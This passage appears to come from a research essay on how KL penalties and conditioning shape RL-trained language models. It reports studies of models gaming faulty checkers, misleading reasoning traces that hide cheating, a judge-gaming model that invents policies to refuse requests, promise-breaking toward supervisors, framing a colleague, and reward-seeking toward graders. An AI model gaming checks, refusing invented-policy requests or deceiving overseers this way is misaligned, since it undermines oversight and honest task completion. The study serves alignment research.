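In the last row, exact conditioning turns a model that almost never cheats into one that always does. Only a strong penalty would prevent this. A β of 0.43 would limit cheating on the impossible task to 1% of answers, but at that β the checker would accept only 35% of answers to the task in the top row.

On that solvable task, a model that always cheats is 3.9 nats further from the base model than the filtered model is. With a β of 0.001, the penalty lowers its score by only 0.0039 of a reward point more, so it does little to prevent a drift into cheating. A model that never cheats is also 0.02 nats further away than the filtered model, so the penalty very slightly discourages removing the cheating. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an example of this problem in which a policy has come to prefer a correct answer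 more strongly than the reference model does, and a penalty that restores the reference model's ratio between two accepted answers makes the policy less accurate.

A tester should calculate cheating's share of the accepted answers separately for each prompt, because exact conditioning can raise the pooled share without changing the share on any prompt. If the training set contains only the 5% task and the impossible one, cheating makes up 3.8% of the answers that the checker accepts from the base model and 51% after exact conditioning. In the small system that Li and colleagues studied, filtering alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

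### When the trained model cheats more than conditioning predicts

To compare a trained model with this prediction, someone has to label accepted answers as proper or cheating, by hand or with a better checker. On the 5% task, 2,000 samples from the base model would yield about 100 accepted answers, two of them cheats. The 95% confidence interval for the base model's share of cheats among accepted answers would then be 0.2% to 7%. If the trained model cheats in 30% of its accepted answers to the same prompt, conditioning can't explain the increase.

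Training logs can't replace the labels. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers, rewards and gradients looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or include some cheats, because cheats earn the same reward as correct answers. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't distinguish the two cases without further knowledge of the task.

Gradient ascent's bias towards common answers doesn't explain why cheating that starts out rare becomes more common. In a three-answer model like the earlier one, with a proper solution, a cheat and a failure, this bias lowers the cheating share from 2% to about 0.16% by the time the checker accepts 90% of answers. Moya and colleagues show that the cheating share grows in this kind of model only if cheats are already more common than correct answers.

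The optimal policy can still cheat most of the time if cheating works more reliably than honest attempts. Suppose the base model cheats in 0.1% of its answers and the cheat always works, while its honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. If training can't raise the success rate of honest attempts, the optimal policy at a β of 0.1 cheats in 93% of its answers.

A model can also carry over a habit from other prompts. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the model's accepted answers on average. Training on the reward alone reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one,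 the share ended at 16%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

This happens because the problems share weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and each problem that rejects it lowers it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems accepting the same mistake no longer mattered. The learning rate also mattered. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, tripling the learning rate increased the rise from about 3 points to 60.

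In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, training moved the model much further from the conditional distribution. The task was to replace digits in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on an equal mix of correct and cheating answers. If the model reproduced that mix, conditioning would leave half of the accepted answers correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

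Other evidence supports the view that the trained model inherits its mistakes from the base model. Li and colleagues cite a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the base model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. They propose that studies disagree partly because some checkers accept mistakes that a model makes on many prompts, while others accept mistakes specific to one prompt.

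### Penalties with learned rewards

The best-known measurements of reward hacking come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, and then trained language models to score well on these imperfect copies, whose scores are the proxy reward. As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell, which they call over-optimisation.

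For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed the formula

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when d is e times as large. By this formula, a run that moves about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence as the best stopping point loses everything it gained.

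Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but its true reward at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The conditioning view can explain this result. Among all distributions at a given divergence from the base model, the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward. A run that gets more proxy reward for the same divergence is therefore closer to the tilted distribution. In this experiment, the penalty seems to have made training more like conditioning, but the extra proxy reward brought no improvement in the true reward.

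A more recent test had a similar outcome. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the 0-to-9 scores given by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the true scores. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores and used them as judges in GRPO training. To test penalties, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first. On ordinary answers, this judge had an agreement coefficient of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect.

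They found similar reward hacking with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This doesn't rule out a benefit from much stronger penalties. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, a model trained with a coefficient of 0.1 can still move ten nats from the reference model for each standard deviation of reward it gains. That is more than enough for the model to go from using a trick one time in a thousand to using it every time.

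The same study shows how hard it is to measure the true reward. gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. One of these models got its scores by refusing the request, inventing a policy that forbade it, and then praising its refusal. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to catch this, but gpt-oss-120b still scored such answers highly. GPT-4.1, a different judge, preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark.

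### Errors that make a penalty useless

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and ask how often the base model's answers get extreme scores. The reward is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

When a reward is heavy-tailed, the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. It gives an extremely high-scoring answer on rare occasions and otherwise answers like the base model. If the extreme scores come from errors and true value is not heavy-tailed, the average true value barely changes.

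The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−x). In each row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Scores the policy seeks | Share of answers | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

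With the heavy tail, shifting probability to more extreme scores achieves the same gain with less KL divergence, and the divergence needed goes to zero as the scores increase. The equivalence with Bayesian updating also fails, because the constant Z that normalises the tilted distribution is infinite at every β. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

Conditioning fails for the same reason. Suppose we keep only answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold, then raise the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the answers we keep falls back to the base model's average. With independent errors whose tail is light enough, and no upper limit on true value, the average true value grows without limit.

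They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Scores for 16,000 answers sampled from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search did find some high-scoring nonsense, but using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The theorem therefore describes a possible failure but probably doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

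Kwa and colleagues think those declines arose because the errors depend on an answer's quality. In their light-tailed example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random errors on middling ones. As the threshold rises, the answers that pass it are increasingly middling ones with large errors, and the average true value falls back to where it started.

### What changes with a right-or-wrong reward

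A reward that is always 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed. To raise its average by 0.5, a model has to change at least half of its answers, so it can't gain much reward while staying close to the original model. It also has no incentive to seek ever higher scores, because all accepted answers score the same. These are advantages over a learned score, but a 0-or-1 reward still can't distinguish proper solutions from cheats that are also accepted.

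Moya and colleagues calculate what a KL penalty guarantees in this case. If K is the divergence from the reference model, the overall probability of cheating can't differ from the reference model's by more than √(K/2). With exact gradient ascent from the reference model, K can't exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by β. For the 5% task and a β of 0.001, K could reach about 950 nats, but the bound restricts cheating only when K is below 2. Guaranteeing that cheating changes by at most ten percentage points would require a β of about 47, which would leave the model almost untrained.

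They stress that the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. On the 5% task, the filtered model is 2.98 nats from the base model and cheats in 2% of its answers. A model at the same distance could cheat in 53% of its answers and otherwise write as the base model does. Exact optimisation would choose the filtered model because it earns more reward, but we can't distinguish the two by KL divergence alone.

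### What has limited the damage

Stopping early does help when the true reward rises before it falls, and a penalty that holds the model near the best distance has the same effect. The difficulty is knowing that distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

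σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more movement brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from about 7 to 13 nats, and the possible gain by a little over a third.

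Experiments by Aouad and colleagues agree with the predicted dependence on M. In one, they tested conditioning on a faulty reward directly by re-weighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential of the proxy reward, instead of training a policy. The best achievable gain in true reward grew with the number of comparisons in the same way as when they picked the highest-scoring answer. So a limited amount of conditioning on an imperfect reward can be useful, if the amount suits the quality of the reward.

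Some evidence also supports resetting the KL penalty's reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that these resets led to policies on which the reward model stayed more accurate. The paper attributes this to flatter optima, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. An explicit penalty on the size of the gradient worked better than a KL penalty across its experiments, including one with a language-model judge. Neither benefit comes from conditioning the original base model, since resets let the policy move further from that model and a gradient penalty doesn't use it.

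Better checking deals with the cause more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model checked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. With a weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while scores from a panel of stronger models levelled off. With a checker that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two scores rose together, although the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria the checker newly credited.

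The effect of a faulty checker depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. One overly generous checker reduced the true reward in every replication, and a second generous checker of a different design did more harm. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker, and found that the trained model's accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend repairing the errors that the model already makes on many prompts.

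Labels for a sample of accepted answers can also correct training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used such labels to reduce the probability of cheats without slowing the growth in acceptance. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers brought accuracy on test prompts to 95.2%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary GRPO.

A KL penalty is some evidence that a run stayed close to conditioning, but conditioning on a wrong reward is not safe in itself. Someone judging a run should estimate how often the base model solves the task properly and how often it cheats before deciding whether staying close to that model is reassuring. The prompts that most need checking are those the base model rarely solves properly, because even a run that matched the filtered model exactly would usually cheat on them.

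## What the test results say about the character of the trained model

A trained model can pass every comparison with the filtered model and still behave unexpectedly on prompts that training never covered. Predicting its behaviour on those prompts requires the conditioning view of characters, which holds that training re-weights authors the base model can already simulate. This view can be true of a training run when the conditioning view of outputs is false, and vice versa.

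### Four ways a run can turn out

| | Behaviour elsewhere comes from a character learned in pretraining | Behaviour elsewhere comes from something that training built |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs match the filtered model on training prompts** | A careful author now writes most of the mathematics, and most of the letters of apology too | A new switch chooses between two old characters |
| **Outputs collapse on training prompts** | Every answer opens with the same word, but the model still acts like a helpful tutor | The model reads industrial sensors by a single method that no human author ever used |

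The top-right case is the easiest to miss, and Marks and colleagues give an example that fits it. A pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the denial is honest because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

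No fixed weighting of an honest Alice and Bob would meet both demands, since Alice fails on the Olympics and Bob fails on everything else after 2020. The switch between them is therefore new. But a model with this switch could still match the filtered model's outputs exactly, because most of the base model's acceptable denials came from Bob and most of its acceptable answers about recent events came from Alice. A tester would need prompts that weren't used in training to find the switch. For example, the tester could wait for a denial and then ask, in the same conversation, about an election in 2023, which a lying Alice could answer but Bob couldn't.

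In the bottom-left case, the outputs depart from the conditional distribution, but the character is familiar. The Qwen model opened its answers with "Alright" far more often than conditioning on success would produce, but many human tutors start that way too.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small project in which Qwen3.5-2B scored its own answers from 0 to 9 during GRPO. All 60 runs started from the same model, but each produced a different one. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be Llama-3, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. The trained versions were largely consistent from one question to the next, although at least one wrote incoherent text. The reward changed along with the model, so the runs had no fixed target they could have failed to reach. Still, the project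 shows that chance events during training can determine which character the model ends up with.

A tester can therefore use pass@k, method shares and probability ratios to identify which row of the table a run belongs in, but these measures provide little evidence about which column it belongs in.

### What researchers expected

In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their 2023 study, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the kind of restraint matters little, based on the penalty experiments by Gao and colleagues. But they noted that those experiments concern how much reward a model gets, while their own hypothesis concerns how it generalises. Penalised models got extra proxy reward, which implies that they had learned a different policy.

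Hubinger and colleagues also treated collapse as a warning. A run that reached the ideal optimum would not collapse, so a model that has collapsed may differ from the ideal in other, more troubling ways. This is only a hint, because a model can lose variety and keep its character, as the table shows. They also saw a possible benefit in collapse. Pretrained models spread their probability widely enough to write things no human would, and collapse could make this less likely.

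Marks and colleagues consider strict conditioning somewhat too strong a view, but they give two reasons to expect characters learned in pretraining to survive. First, later training may teach little that is new, though the evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, a model that can already simulate many goal-directed people can fit the training data by adjusting one of those characters, which is probably easier for gradient descent than building a new agent.

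Both reasons could weaken as reinforcement learning runs get larger. More training gives a model more chances to learn things that pretraining didn't teach, and moves it further from the base model. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters. The second reason would fail if developers trained models on tasks that no human-like character fits, such as interpreting genomic data or running hundreds of factories directly. However, text about each generation of AI assistants ends up on the internet, and later models can learn from it what an assistant is like.

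Marks and colleagues write that they did not find their model less useful as a guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up this training. They describe this as an intuition and give no measurements to support it.

A reader who replied online expects long training to distort the existing character instead of replacing it. The assistant might keep using the word "honest" but stop counting convenient phrasing as dishonest. It might also start seeking information or resources in order to be helpful, then continue after it no longer has that purpose. The resulting character would develop from a pretrained one but resemble nobody in the pretraining text. This outcome fits neither column of the table, and a test that looks only for familiar characters or alien machinery could miss it.

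### Evidence that training selects characters

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training then makes the assistant more like that character everywhere. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for also expressed a wish to harm people. In a more innocent example, models trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

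The bird result is more convincing, because few people other than nineteenth-century writers use those names. Insecure code is more ambiguous, since most people who write it are careless rather than malicious. Suppose careless programmers outnumber saboteurs by 100 to one, but a saboteur is ten times as likely to write a given piece of insecure code. After one example, carelessness is still ten times as likely as sabotage, but after three, sabotage is ten times as likely as carelessness. The prediction therefore depends on treating many training examples as separate pieces of evidence about a single author.

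Inoculation prompting is a more direct test. The trainer keeps the bad answers but changes the prompts to request them. Suppose the pretrained model gives 95% of the weight to a conscientious programmer, who rigs a test unasked in 0.1% of answers, and 5% to a dishonest one, who does so in 10%. One rigged answer raises the dishonest programmer's weight from 5% to 84%. If the prompt asks for a rigged test and both programmers comply equally often, the same answer leaves the weights unchanged. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts asked for insecure code. The theorem about outputs can't explain this, because it doesn't cover unrelated prompts.

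The model may instead have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the ones in training. Ordinary tests would then miss the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers.

Most of these experiments used supervised training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) extended the finding to reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They used DAPO to train Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models on hard programming problems, and left the models three ways to cheat, such as ending the program before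 the tests could fail it. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them, and in another, the models learned about the tricks beforehand from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

Many of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was uneven. The worst model in the version with documents alone, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Its rate was 65% on a test that offered a chance to frame a colleague and averaged about 2% on the other five. A model with a generally malicious character should misbehave on more than one test, so the training may have selected a narrower trait, such as a willingness to shift blame.

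Cheating was not the only cause of the misbehaviour. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the tricks disabled, the 7-billion-parameter model still drifted somewhat towards misbehaviour. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the documents about cheating raised the misbehaviour score before reinforcement learning began. This second result fits the character view, since training on them can also change the kind of character a model predicts for an assistant.

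### What a KL penalty did to the reasoning about cheating

Golechha and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 in the version with prompts. At 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning traces more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without a penalty, the model discussed the trick openly and misbehaved more in other tests. Golechha and colleagues suspect that when the model cheats without discussing it, it has memorised the trick, which would spread less to other situations. The penalty did not reduce misbehaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 4.0% without it and 4.3% at 0.02.

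Exact conditioning would probably not produce these misleading traces. Suppose the base model plans a trick in one of every 1,000 traces and uses it in half of those cases. After an ordinary trace, it uses the trick only once in 100,000 attempts. Among its successful cheats, traces that openly plan the trick would then be about 50 times as common as innocent ones, and conditioning on success would preserve that ratio.

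The placement of the penalty may explain the difference. Standard GRPO penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model. A trace containing a plan for the trick is therefore penalized for being unusual, but gets no credit for making the cheating code that follows less surprising. The full divergence between texts would include that credit. If this is the cause, the penalty made the traces look more like the base model's but made them a worse guide to what the model was doing.

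### Evidence that training does more than select

The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with strict conditioning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to give it a simple probability question (heads) or ask it for a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

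A pure predictor of text should treat a user's coin as fair, whichever outcome the assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the effect. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may predict stories that turn out as the assistant would like. The assistant's traits may also have spread to other characters that the model simulates. Only the first explanation requires a new agent, so the test rules out strict conditioning more clearly than it rules out the view that the model simulates characters. The test also compares a pretrained model with a finished product, so the effect could come from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

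Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Most features found in a pretrained model still work after later training. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, as the character view predicts.

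Some features, however, appear only after later training. They made up less than 1% of the total in a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) that Marks and colleagues cite. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, and even a single feature for refusal could affect a large share of conversations. The count may also be too low, because features that pretraining produced may be easier to interpret with current methods.

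### A growing pull toward the grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about their graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. Reward hacking is different, because a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader.

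The tests used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. For other pairs of copies, the documents described a conflict between the grader and either OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

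On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to favor the grader over each rival grew between the early and late checkpoints. Its tendency to favor one rival over another changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it.

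| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did at 87%. A character who only wants to finish the job would not become honest on learning that the grader rewards honesty, so this experiment suggests something more than eagerness to complete tasks. It doesn't show that the model wants reward in every setting. In a discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one participant doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thought its drive to solve tasks was limited to certain kinds of coding.

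Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a broader tendency to please the grader from its training.

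The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This may mean that Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

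Olmo does change in how often it mentions that it may be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports a rate of about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raises the rate substantially, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers brings it back down, and reinforcement learning raises it again. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice tests without caring how it scores.

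### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The basic idea can be worked out on the ideal path of tilted distributions. If z measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, then as the total tilt τ grows,

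dE[z]/dτ = Cov(z, r),

the covariance of the trait with the reward. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate μ, this equals μ(1 − μ) times the difference between the trait's average in correct answers and its average in incorrect ones. A trait can therefore spread even if it does nothing to make answers correct.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a small table of possible answers. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if none of the available answers showed it.

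Based on a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A hypothetical case illustrates why. Suppose one answer in 1,000 comes from a character who thinks about the grader, and this character succeeds 90% of the time while others succeed 30% of the time. Conditioning on success in one environment raises the character's share only to about 0.3%. If ten environments each count as separate evidence about the same author, the odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 59 to one in the character's favor. The odds of a trick that works in only one environment would not rise in the other nine.

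Under this kind of accumulation, a low initial probability does little to prevent a character from becoming likely. If the character began at one in a million, six or seven more environments would offset that. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can likewise offset a lower initial probability of reasoning about reward.

### Which of these runs had a KL penalty

| Experiment | Kind of training | KL penalty |
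|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and archaic bird names | Supervised | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's November 2025 study | Reinforcement learning | Unknown |
| Golechha and colleagues, tricks described in prompts | DAPO | 0, 0.005 or 0.02 |
| Golechha and colleagues, tricks learned from documents | DAPO | None |
| Coin flips with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All training after pretraining | Unknown |
| o3 checkpoints | Reinforcement learning | Unknown |
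| Redwood Research's cheating models | Reinforcement learning | Unknown |

Only the experiment with described tricks varied the KL penalty, and its results differed between models, so these studies can't establish whether a KL penalty preserves a model's character. Knowing o3's KL coefficient would be of limited help, because a penalty acts on the training prompts, and Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour on other tasks after further fine-tuning.

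### Whether reward-seeking could itself be a selected character

Pretraining text includes many people who work to satisfy an examiner, such as students who study only what will be on the test. It also includes stories and research papers about AI systems that pursue reward. Training could make the model more likely to act as one of these characters without creating a new one. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case in which people reward a model for images they find beautiful. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval, and either would be a conditional of the pretrained model.

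The o3 results are evidence against the idea that training produced an all-purpose flatterer, because such a character should also have become more responsive to users and to OpenAI's leadership. The results are still consistent with a more specific character, such as an AI that cares about its score.

One way to tell a selected character from new machinery is to look for traits that don't affect reward. The models that learned old bird names also picked up nineteenth-century facts, because the two occur together in pretraining text. Similarly, a model that has taken on the character of an anxious student should talk about marks and rivals even in ungraded conversations. If training had instead built machinery to track graders, there would be no reason to expect those habits.

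Changing the pretraining data would be a stronger test, but an expensive one. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to pretraining text and found that the finished assistant behaved worse. Researchers could similarly add or remove text about reward-seeking AI, then train both models with identical reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning selects a reward-seeking character already learned in pretraining, reward-seeking should appear sooner in the model pretrained on more of that text. If it appears equally fast in both, reinforcement learning probably built it. The amount of variety in training has to stay fixed, since enough variety might bring out even a very rare character.

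Researchers could also trace the internal features involved. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not, and that this distinction grows during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Researchers could next look for that grader representation in the pretrained model. If it already responds to passages about people pleasing an inspector, training has probably reused an existing character, as it did with the questionable characters in GPT-4o. If nothing like it exists before reinforcement learning, the case that training built new machinery is much stronger.

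Outside researchers could run most of these tests on Olmo 3, using its published data and checkpoints. But they would first need a training run that makes it seek reward, because vigji found no such effect in the released checkpoints.
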